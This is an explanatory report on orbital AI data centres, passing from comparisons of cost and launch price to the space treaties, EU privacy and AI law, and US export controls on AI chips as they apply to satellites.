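Forethought spreads a ground site's cost over 20 years and a satellite's over five. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers, so lower launch prices explain only part of the drop in cost.

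Even if satellites and launches were free, orbit would save only 30% to 40% of the total cost, because chips make up the rest. That saving would quickly disappear if the chips were less productive there. If they did 10% less useful work, the loss would be worth about $2.6 billion.

The saving comes mainly from electricity. Forethought estimates that the solar array needed to supply one kilowatt around the clock weighs 17.56 kg and costs $1,198. This includes spare panel, because cheap silicon cells lose about 8% of their output a year in orbit. A ground site with its own solar panels, twelve hours of batteries and a gas turbine for backup costs $5,590 per kilowatt. The array in orbit is cheaper if

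17.56 × launch price + 1,198 < 5,590

which means a launch price below $250 per kilogram. A site with only solar panels and batteries needs so much storage that it costs $20,307 per kilowatt, and orbit beats it at anything under about $1,090. Grid power is harder to beat. Van Berkel puts the energy bill of a 1 GW site at $0.6 billion a year, or $3,000 per kilowatt over five years, and the array matches that only at about $100 per kilogram.

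Forethought expects the radiators that cool the satellites to make up 2% to 5% of the total cost, less than cooling costs on the ground. This estimate assumes thin carbon-fibre panels that nobody has flown at this size. If the radiators were as heavy as those on the International Space Station, the total cost would rise by more than $8 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, or by $3.5 billion at $100.

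### Chips that nobody can replace

Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing fails permanently each year, so 0.91⁵, or 62%, still works after five years. An operator on the ground also has to replace failed chips, but can connect the new ones to the existing power and cooling. In orbit, the solar panels and radiators that served a failed chip go to waste. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware except chips. This accounts for about $6 billion of the total at a launch price of $250 per kilogram and $2.6 billion at $100.

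The 38% allowance for failures falls between the amounts needed for two different goals. The satellites lose 38% of their capacity only by the end of the fifth year, and about 20% on average. An operator would need to launch about 25% extra to get the same total amount of computing as without failures, or 60% extra to still have the full gigawatt on the last day.

Forethought's 9% comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 GPUs had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. That rate would give 17 failures per 100 GPUs over a year, so Forethought must have left out about half of them. Some of the failures it counted may have needed only a restart, not a new chip.

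The model also assumes that chips fail as often in orbit as on the ground. If they failed twice as often in orbit, 63% would be dead after five years, and replacing the extra dead chips would cost over $6 billion. In the $100 case, orbit is only $1.8 billion cheaper than the cheapest ground site, so it would become more expensive.

### Why the estimates disagree

An online calculator built by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, gives a much worse result for orbit. It estimates that 1 GW for five years would cost $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality* gives those totals as of 20 July 2026. *Crunching the numbers*, a March 2026 Economist article, gives the same totals and lists the assumptions behind them.

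McCalip's result differs from Forethought's partly because he leaves out the chips, which would add $15–30 billion to both the orbital and ground costs and reduce his ratio from 3.2 to about 2. Without chips, the two models have similar ground costs, $11.2–16.9 billion for Forethought and $15.9 billion for McCalip. Their orbital costs differ much more, since Forethought's most expensive case without chips is $22.6 billion, less than half of McCalip's figure.

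That part of the gap comes from assumptions. The Economist article changed McCalip's inputs step by step:

| Launch price | Computing power per kg of satellite | Satellite cost per watt | Chips failing per year | Cost in orbit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500/kg | 37 W | $22 | 9% | 51.1 |
| $500/kg | 70 W | $5 | 9% | 16.7 |
| $200/kg | 70 W | $5 | 9% | 12.1 |
| $200/kg | 70 W | $5 | 5% | 11.1 |

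The biggest drop, from $51.1 billion to $16.7 billion, happens with the launch price unchanged and comes mostly from the cheaper satellite. Cutting the satellite's cost from $22 to $5 a watt saves $17 billion per gigawatt before any allowance for failures, while its lower weight saves about $6 billion.

McCalip estimates that the Starlink satellites SpaceX builds now cost $22 a watt, and Starcloud expects to achieve $5. An AI satellite would probably cost less than a Starlink one because it doesn't need the expensive antennas. But nobody has built a data-centre satellite at $5 a watt, and Starcloud has an interest in a low figure. There is even less evidence for the 5% failure rate. Johnston told The Economist that GPUs had worked better in space than Starcloud expected, but didn't want to share exact figures.

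Google's estimate is narrower still. According to TechTarget, a Google paper of June 2026 puts orbital power at about $14,700 per kilowatt per year at today's prices, against $570 to $3,000 for a US data centre. At $200 per kilogram, the orbital figure falls to about $810. The launch price behind the higher figure is $3,600, so the price and the result both fall by a factor of 18. That is only possible if launch is the only cost counted. The arithmetic confirms it for a Starlink V2 Mini satellite, which weighs 575 kg, supplies about 28 kW and lasts five years:

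575 × 3,600 / (28 × 5) ≈ $14,800 per kilowatt per year

The comparison excludes the cost of the satellite itself. At Starcloud's $5 a watt, the satellite would add $1,000 per kilowatt per year, and the total of about $1,800 would still be within the range for the ground. At $22 a watt, it would add $4,400 and put orbit well above that range.

The cost of launching a satellite is its weight multiplied by the launch price per kilogram, so weight matters as much as price. Elon Musk claims 100 kW per ton, or 10 kg per kilowatt. SpaceX's figure for AI1 and Starcloud's target both work out at 14 kg per kilowatt, and McCalip's Starlink figure at 27 kg. Turyshev uses about 40 kg. Harper (2026), in *The $200/kg Threshold*, estimates 41.4 kg, with a range from 21 to 78 kg. At $200 per kilogram, launching 1 GW would cost $2 billion with Musk's figure and $8.3 billion with Harper's.

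Harper allows $8 million per megawatt for building the spacecraft, compared with $10–14 million for a building on the ground with its power and cooling. That leaves $2–6 million per megawatt to launch 41.4 tonnes, or roughly $50–150 per kilogram. Turyshev's method gives $250–1,000 per kilogram, but that must cover both building and launching the satellite. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times Turyshev's figure.

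### What Starship costs now

No rocket on sale today comes close to these prices. The Economist article gives about $1,500 per kilogram for a Falcon Heavy and $3,400 for a Falcon 9. The estimates therefore depend on Starship, which SpaceX wants to make fully reusable. Forethought calculates its cost per kilogram as

(60 / b + 30 / s + r) / m

where $60 million is the cost of the booster, $30 million that of the ship (the upper stage that reaches orbit), b and s are the number of flights each makes, r is the running cost of a flight in millions of dollars and m the payload in thousands of tonnes. With ten flights each, running costs of $5 million and 150 tonnes on board, the result is $93 per kilogram. With 25 flights each and lower running costs, it is about $51, and with 100 it is $19. A Starship that flies only once costs about $475 per kilogram, because it needs no fuel for landing and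 can lift 200 tonnes.

SpaceX first put Starship into orbit in September 2026. The 15th flight, in November, was the second to carry working Starlink satellites, according to Cyprus Mail's *SpaceX to attempt first Starship spacecraft recovery on land in 15th flight* (2026). The ship made 14 orbits and was the first to be caught by the launch tower's mechanical arms. SpaceX lost the booster in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm cut short its return, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*.

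SpaceX had caught boosters three times before and flown two of them again. But it has never flown a ship twice, and the one it caught in November will go on display (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*). In cost terms, the November flight used up a whole rocket, which by Forethought's formula comes to about $630 per kilogram for a full load of 150 tonnes. Musk expects weekly launches by the first half of 2027. Ten flights per vehicle is plausible, since Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times. But the ship has to survive a much hotter re-entry than a booster, and Musk has called its heat shield the biggest remaining problem.

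Forethought's figures are SpaceX's own launch costs, and other companies pay more. The Economist article estimates that a Falcon launch costs SpaceX about a quarter of what it charges. With the same margin, customers would pay about $370 per kilogram on a Starship that flies ten times. To charge $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would need to get its cost down to $25, which takes between 50 and 100 flights per vehicle. Orbital computing could therefore pay off for SpaceX years before it does for Google or Starcloud, if they buy their launches from SpaceX.

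### Whether speed matters more than price

Some sceptics object to the timing more than to the idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Musk's plans "ridiculous" and said that "we are not there yet". OpenAI competes with Musk's xAI for computing power, so Altman has a stake in the matter. Bill Ray of Gartner goes further and calls the spending a bubble, but neither man gives a cost model.

The consulting firm BCG estimates that orbital data centres today cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground. It expects them to become technically feasible at scale within five to ten years but doubts that they will compete on cost, even with realistic improvements. Bain & Company estimates that a 100 MW system in orbit today costs about 50% more per kilowatt than one on the ground, and thinks orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s. Such ratios depend heavily on whether they include the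 cost of the chips. Adding chips to McCalip's figures cut his ratio by more than a third.

The main answer to the sceptics is that orbital computing could succeed without being cheaper if it can be deployed sooner. Patrick Bowen, who runs the chip start-up Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX "just needs to be faster". He argues that waits for generators are approaching a decade, so companies could soon own GPUs that they can't switch on. Sightline Climate, a research firm cited in the Economist article, estimates that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 could be late. Forethought reports queues of up to five years for a grid connection in many parts of the United States.

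If a company already owns $25.6 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years, each year they sit idle costs it $5.1 billion. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, orbit costs $10.6 billion more than a site on the grid, so it would pay off if the grid connection took over two years longer than the launch. Few companies would buy the chips that early, though. For those that wait, the cost of delay is lost business, which is harder to estimate.

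Data centres on the ground can also run without the grid. In Forethought's model, one powered only by its own solar panels and batteries costs $42.5 billion, 13% more than one on the grid. Orbit becomes cheaper than that only at launch prices somewhat under $200 per kilogram. xAI used on-site gas turbines to get its Memphis data centre running in 122 days. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, concludes that data centres in space make sense only if demand for AI computing far exceeds the capacity that can be built on the ground.

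Building in orbit isn't a faster way to add computing yet either. US approvals limit Starship to 145 launches a year, which Forethought estimates could carry about 0.5 GW of computing. With SpaceX's much lighter AI1 design and 150 tonnes on each flight, the same number of launches could carry about 1.5 GW. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that the limit won't delay orbital data centres, because the current US government favours commercial space companies. But the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbit to take a substantial share of new computing.

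### How much computing might move

Forethought expects orbit to have no meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first. It thinks much or even most new capacity in the 2030s could credibly go into space. BCG expects 10% to 15% of the AI data-centre market to be in orbit by 2040. This forecast is compatible with BCG's doubts about cost if orbit takes work that data centres on the ground have no room for.

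In Forethought's two scenarios, the amount of AI computing in orbit depends heavily on how soon Starship becomes rapidly reusable. In the slow scenario, this happens only in mid-2030, and 18 ships make 1,095 flights in 2031, putting about 4 GW into orbit. In the fast one, Starship is rapidly reusable by 2027, the fleet makes more than 10,000 flights in a year, and up to 100 GW is in orbit by the end of 2030. That is about as much as forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by then. SpaceX flew Starship four times in the first eleven months of 2026, so the slow scenario looks much closer to the truth.

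SpaceX aims to add 100 GW a year in orbit. Van Berkel points out that this is well above what McKinsey expects the whole world to add for either AI training or AI inference in 2030. Forethought suspects that by the time Starship flies often enough, chip supply will be the limit rather than launches. Every rack sent into orbit would then be one that a ground site could have used, so any advantage in building faster in orbit would matter little.

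## Whose law applies to a computer in orbit

The FCC ruled on Starmind's radio but not its computing, so the rules on AI and privacy have to come from somewhere else. For a data centre on the ground, the first place to look is the law of the country where it stands. Orbit belongs to no country, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming any part of space as territory. But the treaty and two later conventions determine which states are responsible for a satellite (United Nations, 2002).

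### What the treaties settle

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. A company needs "authorization and continuing supervision" from "the appropriate State Party". The treaty doesn't define "appropriate". The appropriate state could be the company's home country, the country that registers the satellite or the country it is launched from, and more than one may qualify.

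Under Article VIII, the country that has a space object on its register, called the state of registry, "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it in space, so it can apply its own law to what happens on board. Launching an object doesn't change who owns it, and the owner may be based in a country other than the state of registry.

Under the Registration Convention, in force since 1976, only a "launching State" can be the state of registry. A launching State is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states qualify, they decide together which will register the object, and they may make a separate agreement about jurisdiction.

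The state of registry must tell the UN when and where a space object was launched, its basic orbit and its "general function". Anyone can read the UN's register, but at most it would show that a satellite is a data centre, because states don't have to report how powerful its chips are or who uses them.

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must also compensate victims on the ground or in aircraft, even if nobody was careless. For a collision in space, it pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. If there are several launching states, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. Governments settle such claims through diplomacy. If they haven't settled within a year, either side can call for a commission, but its award is binding only if both agreed to be bound.

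The convention defines damage as death, injury, other harm to health, or loss of property. Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) point out in *In orbit*, an article for the International Bar Association, that this definition doesn't fit the losses a data centre is most likely to cause, such as data breaches, outages and lost files. They advise operators and customers to divide those risks by contract.

### One satellite, four countries

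Suppose an Indian company wants to run a chatbot from orbit. Its subsidiary in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) pays to launch a satellite from Florida, and the UAE registers the satellite. A woman in Berlin describes her symptoms to the chatbot and asks what medicine to take.

The rocket left from Florida, so the UAE can register the satellite only if it "procured" the launch. Because the convention's definition refers to states, lawyers can dispute whether a private company's purchase counts. Still, governments often register satellites that their companies paid others to launch. The United States is also a launching state, so it has a say in who registers the satellite.

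| Country | Connection | What it can regulate |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | register | the satellite and what it does in space; it can set conditions for the operator or order it to switch the computers off |
| India | parent company | the company's conduct, through its directors, staff and money; India may also be an "appropriate" state under Article VI |
| United States | launch site | whether the satellite may launch, and whether any American chips may go with it |
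| Germany | user | the service the company offers in Germany, under German and EU law |

If the satellite fell on a house in Kenya, Kenya could claim the full cost of the damage from the United States because the satellite launched from US territory, even though the United States neither owns nor controls it. This gives the US government a reason to check foreign satellites before they launch from its territory.

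If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and the woman fell ill, the harm to her health would resemble "damage". But Germany would have to argue that the space object caused the harm. That is a difficult case to make under a convention about debris and collisions, so she would do better to sue the company.

If the company sold the satellite after launch to a Brazilian firm that then ran it, the UAE would keep jurisdiction. Brazil could not become the state of registry, because it was not a launching state. The two governments could agree on who supervises the satellite, but the treaties don't oblige them to.

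### Laws that follow the user

Many laws on AI and data depend on who provides a service and who uses it, so the satellite's register matters less to them.

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever their offices are. The Indian company falls under it because it offers its chatbot in Germany. The Act also covers providers and professional users outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If the company ranked job applicants on its satellite and sent a Spanish employer only the ranking, the Act would apply to the company even though the ranking system was never on sale in Europe.

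The scope of this rule is unclear. The Act's binding article refers to output used in the EU, while the introductory text refers to output intended for use there. If a Bolivian agency bought a flood map made in orbit and a researcher in the Netherlands later downloaded it, the map would meet the first description but not the second.

The extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations also depend on whether the developer offers the model in the EU, not on whether it was trained on the ground or in orbit. A company that trained such a model on satellites and did not offer it in the EU would not have these duties. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and armed forces are among the most likely early customers for computing in orbit.

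The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), could reach a computer in orbit in four ways, as Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, explains:

- The operator has an establishment in the EU, even a small one, and handles the data in connection with its work there.
- It offers goods or services to people in the EU.
- It monitors how people in the EU behave.
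- A member state's law applies under public international law, as it does in that state's embassies.

The Indian company falls under the second. The fourth could cover satellites directly. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's privacy regulators, apply the fourth to ships on a member state's register, and Giannoni-Crystal argues that the same reasoning extends to satellites. If she is right, a Brazilian company that served only Brazilians from a satellite on Luxembourg's register would have to follow the GDPR, and so would have a reason to register the satellite elsewhere.

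Some American privacy laws also apply based on where the affected people live. New York and California require even out-of-state companies to report data breaches that affect their residents.

### When data leaves Europe

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. Lupi and de Sá e Frade ask whether processing on a satellite registered outside the EU counts as a transfer, and doubt that the usual safeguards suit automatic processing in orbit.

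The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) answer much of the question, although the board wrote them with companies on the ground in mind. They set three conditions for a transfer. A company or public body subject to the GDPR (the exporter) must hold the data, it must send the data, or give access to it, to a separate organisation (the importer), and the importer must be outside the EU.

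| Situation | Is it a transfer? |
|---|---|
| The woman in Berlin types her question straight into the UAE operator's chatbot | No. She is a private person, not an exporter, but the operator must still follow the GDPR. |
| A Berlin hospital sends patient records to the UAE operator for analysis | Yes. The hospital needs a safeguard such as a suitable contract. |
| A Berlin company analyses its customers' data on a satellite it runs itself | No, as long as nobody else gets the data. The company remains fully responsible. |

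On this reading, it makes no difference whether the satellite was above France or Russia at the time. The country of registration can still matter, because the EDPB wants companies to consider the risk that a foreign government will demand the data, even when there is no transfer. If the Berlin company's satellite were on the UAE's register, for example, the UAE could use its Article VIII jurisdiction to make such a demand.

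Data-localisation laws are harder to apply because they require companies to keep data in a particular country. Russia requires databases of its citizens' personal data to be on Russian territory. No part of orbit is anyone's territory, so on a plain reading even a database on a Russian satellite would break that rule. India's central bank requires payment companies to store their data only in India, but lets them process it abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day. A satellite could probably process an Indian payment under that rule, but it couldn't store the data permanently.

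*From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (Naser, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that takes such rules into account when it assigns jobs to satellites, and that logs where the data went. If the law depends on the operator, where the satellite is registered and the ground station, the software may need little more than a list of permitted satellites and stations, and would rarely need to know which country a satellite is passing over.

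### Is orbit a legal vacuum?

Vishal Sharma's commentary for JURIST, *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), makes the strongest version of this claim. He argues that no court on Earth can seize a server in orbit and that no treaty obliges the launching state to enforce another country's privacy laws. He expects "Legal Ghost Ships" that no democratic audit or subpoena can reach. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026), an article for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, adds that the treaties deal with objects and that data is not a launched object. LaRivee and Petit fear that space could become a "tax haven for data".

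Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty is a good answer to much of the question of whose law applies. A country with jurisdiction over a server can regulate what the server does, as Germany regulates servers in Frankfurt without a treaty on data. Sharma misquotes Article VI, which gives the duty of supervision to the "appropriate" state, not the launching state. Lupi and de Sá e Frade conclude that orbital data centres are "not in a regulatory vacuum".

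But Article VIII only gives a state the power to regulate, and the state might not use it. No US agency licenses computing in space, as the Starmind case showed. According to *Space-based Data Centers*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project's technology-industry policy site, the United States generally assumes that rules for an activity on the ground also apply in space, though many are impractical there. The country therefore has law that could apply to Starmind's computing, but nobody is clearly responsible for supervising it, even though Article VI requires supervision.

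Enforcement is also difficult, mainly because a company can be outside a regulator's reach whether its computers are in orbit or on the ground. Giannoni-Crystal describes how Italy's privacy regulator ordered a suspension of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in 2025. The app disappeared from app stores, but the website stayed online. DeepSeek's computers were on the ground, but the regulator struggled to enforce its order because the company had no presence in the EU and wouldn't cooperate. The EDPB has called enforcement against companies without property in the EU "very difficult, if not impossible".

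Orbital operators still need ground stations, assets and customers, so Giannoni-Crystal thinks regulators can act against them somewhere. She expects this to become harder if operators come to depend less on the ground. A company that sells to the public will always need a way to collect payment, but one that trains models in orbit for its own use has no customers for a foreign regulator to reach.

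The opposite worry is that too many laws apply. The law firm Jones Walker imagines a US company processing Europeans' data in orbit while China and Russia claim that their laws apply whenever the satellite passes overhead. Those two claims would have little basis, because the Outer Space Treaty lets every state use space freely and rules out sovereignty there. The overlap between US and EU law would remain, but any American cloud company with European customers already faces it. The scholarly article *On-Orbit Data Processing* argues that existing privacy rules may apply in certain circumstances, but that complicated jurisdiction and weak enforcement limit their effect.

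### The digital flag state

A ship on the high seas is under the law of the country whose flag it flies. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026) sets out a proposal by Joseph Yaffe to treat data on satellites in the same way. Yaffe is an executive at Aetherflux, which plans data centres in orbit and would benefit from the rule.

He gives the example of a US bank that sends a fraud-detection model to a satellite. Twenty minutes later, the satellite passes over a country under US sanctions, and the bank's lawyers can't be sure that it hasn't exported the model. Yaffe proposes three principles:

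1. A satellite with a US licence counts as US soil for privacy and export rules, provided that hardware controls keep foreign actors out.
2. Other countries' data laws apply only at the ground stations where data goes up or comes down. In between, only the flag state's law applies.
3. Flying over a country doesn't trigger its data laws.

The third already follows from the Outer Space Treaty, though an official statement might reassure the bank. Any government can do the first within its own law. The United States has done something similar for patents since 1990, by treating an invention made on an American space object as made in the United States.

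Yaffe's second principle is the real change, and the EU has little reason to accept it. The GDPR already protects the woman in Berlin when a server in Virginia handles her question, so counting a satellite as US soil would not remove that protection. The second principle would remove it for as long as her data was in orbit. Yaffe would also require cryptographic proof that nobody had tampered with the hardware, but this only keeps outsiders away from the data and doesn't restrict what the operator does with it.

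### Registering where the rules are weakest

If only the flag state's law applied, companies would have a strong reason to register their satellites in countries with lenient rules. Shipowners have long done this in countries such as Panama and Liberia. The Disruptive Competition Project warns that satellite operators could do the same, and wants Congress to prevent it.

The treaties make flags of convenience harder to use for satellites than for ships. Only a launching state can register a satellite, so a country with no part in the launch can't sell its flag. A launching state also takes on liability, which could be very large for a constellation of thousands. A company that launches from Florida needs the agreement of the United States to register its satellites in another country, because the United States is a launching state too.

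These barriers are low. A company can set up a subsidiary in a lenient country and buy the launch through it, as in the UAE example. The United States has generally left it to foreign customers' governments to register their satellites. An operator could also offer to insure the lenient country against claims. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but Schmidt-Tedd and Mick, in *Artículo VIII*, a commentary on the treaty article, question whether this requirement should apply to satellites.

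Registering a satellite in a lenient country would help a chatbot company with European customers very little, because the AI Act and the GDPR would still apply. It would be more useful to a company that trained a large model in orbit, used it internally and had its headquarters in an equally lenient country. Laws that protect users wouldn't apply to that company, so only the state of registry, the home country and the launch country would have a clear claim to regulate it.

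The EU's proposed Space Act may further limit the benefit of registering satellites in a lenient country. In the version that Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe, certain companies could supply data from space in the EU only if the satellites that generated it were on the Union's register. That register is separate from the national ones and open to foreign operators, so a company could register its satellites in a lenient country and still supply data in Europe, but it would generally have to meet the EU's rules on safety, resilience and sustainability in space.

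The text is still changing. A compromise by Cyprus, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, covers any "space-based data provider" inside or outside the EU, according to *From Satellites to Data*. The duties apply to a company only if supplying such data is its sole service or a decisive part of it. Oh Lam (2026), in *Space-Based Data Providers in the EU and U.S.*, criticises the definition as circular and unlike any established category in EU law. A chatbot's answer from orbit is data from space, but it is hard to tell whether the company behind the chatbot would be a "provider" of it.

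### Countries without rockets

It is unclear whether countries that don't launch satellites have any say in how orbits are used. *Space race or space divide*, an opinion essay in The Space Review, notes that the Outer Space Treaty calls the use of space "the province of all mankind", while a few companies and governments decide how to fill low orbits. It calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centres until there are international rules that include developing countries.

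The treaty gives these countries few legal tools. The same article that refers to all mankind lets every state use space without asking the others. Under Article IX, a country that expects another's project to cause harmful interference can request consultations, but it can't veto the project. In the 1976 Bogotá Declaration, eight equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the parts of geostationary orbit above them, but other states did not accept the claim.

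The essay also warns about dependence. It reports that during the conflict between the United States and Iran, satellite companies stopped selling images of the region because of pressure from the US government. A foreign government could cut off computing in the same way. Foreign cloud services on the ground already carry this risk, but a data centre in Nairobi is at least subject to Kenyan courts, taxes and inspectors. Kenya would lose that leverage if the same company served it from orbit.

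A country without its own rocket can still have jurisdiction over a satellite, because buying a launch makes it a launching state and lets it register the satellite itself. At ADA Space's 2025 average price of about $2.6 million per satellite, many governments could probably afford a small system, though they would still depend on foreign suppliers for the chips and the launch.

The essay's most persuasive objection is crowding, which owning a few satellites would not solve. Every operator in low orbit, including countries with only one or two satellites, would have to steer around a million Starmind satellites. A moratorium would prevent that, but it would need the consent of the United States and China, whose companies have the most to lose from it.

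## Export controls when the chip leaves the Earth

A country that buys its own satellite still needs chips for it, and nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs, software or tools. US export law therefore applies to them almost anywhere on Earth. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly work by requiring a licence when a controlled item moves between countries. Orbit complicates this because a chip in orbit isn't in any country.

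### What needs a licence

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The fastest H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the main limit for data-centre chips at 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Edge processors like the Myriad X have a TPP hundreds of times lower than the main limit.

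Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, such as those made in Taiwan. BIS restated that rule in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 and has kept it. A chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server "or other item", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A satellite seems to be such an item.

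The strictest treatment applies to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but loosened one part of the policy this year. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Sellers must meet conditions, including checks on remote access. The chips must also pass through a US laboratory for testing, so they would presumably face a 25% import tariff, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Few sellers seem to have taken that route. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI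 chips* reports that Nvidia said in August its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero.

Under BIS (2026) guidance on subsidiaries, issued on 31 May, a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates. A Chinese firm's branch in Malaysia is therefore treated as Chinese.

### The November rule on remote access

Chinese firms could still rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. On 19 November 2026, BIS put an interim final rule into force to stop them from doing so through data centres in third countries, as BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* explains. Such a rule takes effect at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

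The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will give companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s for this limit. The limit also applies to data centres that share work over a network, so dividing the chips among several buildings doesn't avoid it.

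Senders must collect information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers, and can't avoid the rule by not asking. If the data centre won't provide this information, National Law Review treats the refusal as a red flag that the sender must resolve before going ahead, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the law will presume that the sender knew. The duty also covers indirect use, so a data centre that rents chips to a Swiss company needs to consider whether that company is training models for a Chinese one.

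A later change of use can also require a licence, even for chips that have been abroad for years. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

BIS also claims that an older rule already covered chips when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of their computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about such past arrangements contestable. Similarly, Nvidia won't sell to customers who rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*.

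### A launch is not an export

Section 734.18 of the regulations lists activities that don't count as exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) or transfers within a foreign country. The first entry in BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* is "Launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space." eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, part of the separate rules for military goods, contains the same words.

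The principle that a launch is not an export is older than either set of rules. Until Congress reworded it in 1998, a US statute stated that a launched payload "is not, because of the launch, an export", according to revision notes on CustomsMobile. The current version keeps this rule and adds that a spacecraft's return is not an import. BIS therefore probably couldn't treat launches as exports unless Congress changed the statute.

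The exemption covers only the launch. Sending an H100 from California to a launch site in India is an ordinary export to India, even if the chip spends only two weeks there before launch.

Under another entry, sending software or technical data isn't an export if it is unclassified, encrypted to federal standards all the way from sender to recipient, and not deliberately stored in a D:5 country. This suits satellites that relay data better than satellites that compute, because a processor normally has to decrypt a model to run it. The exemption also doesn't apply if the sender gives a third party, such as the satellite's operator, the means to decrypt the model.

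### A US satellite with a foreign customer

Suppose SpaceX launches an AI1 satellite from Florida and rents out its 72 Rubin GPUs. The chips belong to an American company, and the launch isn't an export. A company in Jakarta can send questions and get answers without a licence for the chips, although shipping the same chips to Jakarta would usually require one.

If a customer in Shanghai rented the whole satellite, whether it exceeded the limit would depend on which of Nvidia's performance ratings was used. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers for inference and 35 × 10¹⁵ for training, which gives a TPP of 200,000 or 140,000. The satellite's total would be 14.4 million, above the limit, or 10.1 million, below it. Two satellites sharing work by laser would exceed the limit with either rating.

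The rental would need a licence if those GPUs were in Malaysia, but it probably doesn't need one when they are on a satellite. The November rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and on a plain reading none of these has happened. The regulations define a transfer as a change of use or user within one foreign country, so a new customer for a satellite doesn't count. Lawyers could also argue about whether a satellite is a "data center", but that question matters only if there has been an export. AI1 is in much the same position as a data centre in Texas, which can also serve foreign customers without exporting its chips.

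BIS could argue that this defeats the purpose of the rule. But National Law Review's summary doesn't mention satellites or any change to the launch exemption, and a court would start with the defined terms. Other laws would still exclude some customers. US sanctions, for example, forbid most business with Iran and North Korea, whatever equipment is involved.

A Canadian operator that imported Rubin chips to build its own satellite would be worse off than SpaceX, because the chips would be exported to Canada. If a satellite counts as a data centre, the seller would have to ask about customers and warn the operator that a later change of use might need permission.

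Privacy protections may also make customer checks harder. Starcloud encrypts sensitive jobs, so although it can still check who its customers are, it would have trouble finding out whether one of them is training a model for somebody else. In most cases, the operator could send the trained model down to the customer without a licence, because the November rule removed a control on the parameters of the most advanced models. BIS had introduced that control in January 2025 but never enforced it.

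### The same satellite, sold abroad

Selling a satellite that is already in orbit can count as an export. Section 734.13, reproduced in BIS's *Export*, covers an American who transfers "registration, control, or ownership" of a spacecraft. For most spacecraft, the transfer counts only if the recipient is in a D:5 country or is a national of one. If the spacecraft is built to service, assemble or supply others, a transfer to any foreign country counts. The wording was the same in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Export*.

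A sale to a Chinese company would therefore need a licence, and BIS would almost certainly refuse it. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) moved commercial satellites from the State Department's arms rules to Commerce's control. Slides by Kevin Wolf, a senior Commerce official at the time, list a policy of denial for China.

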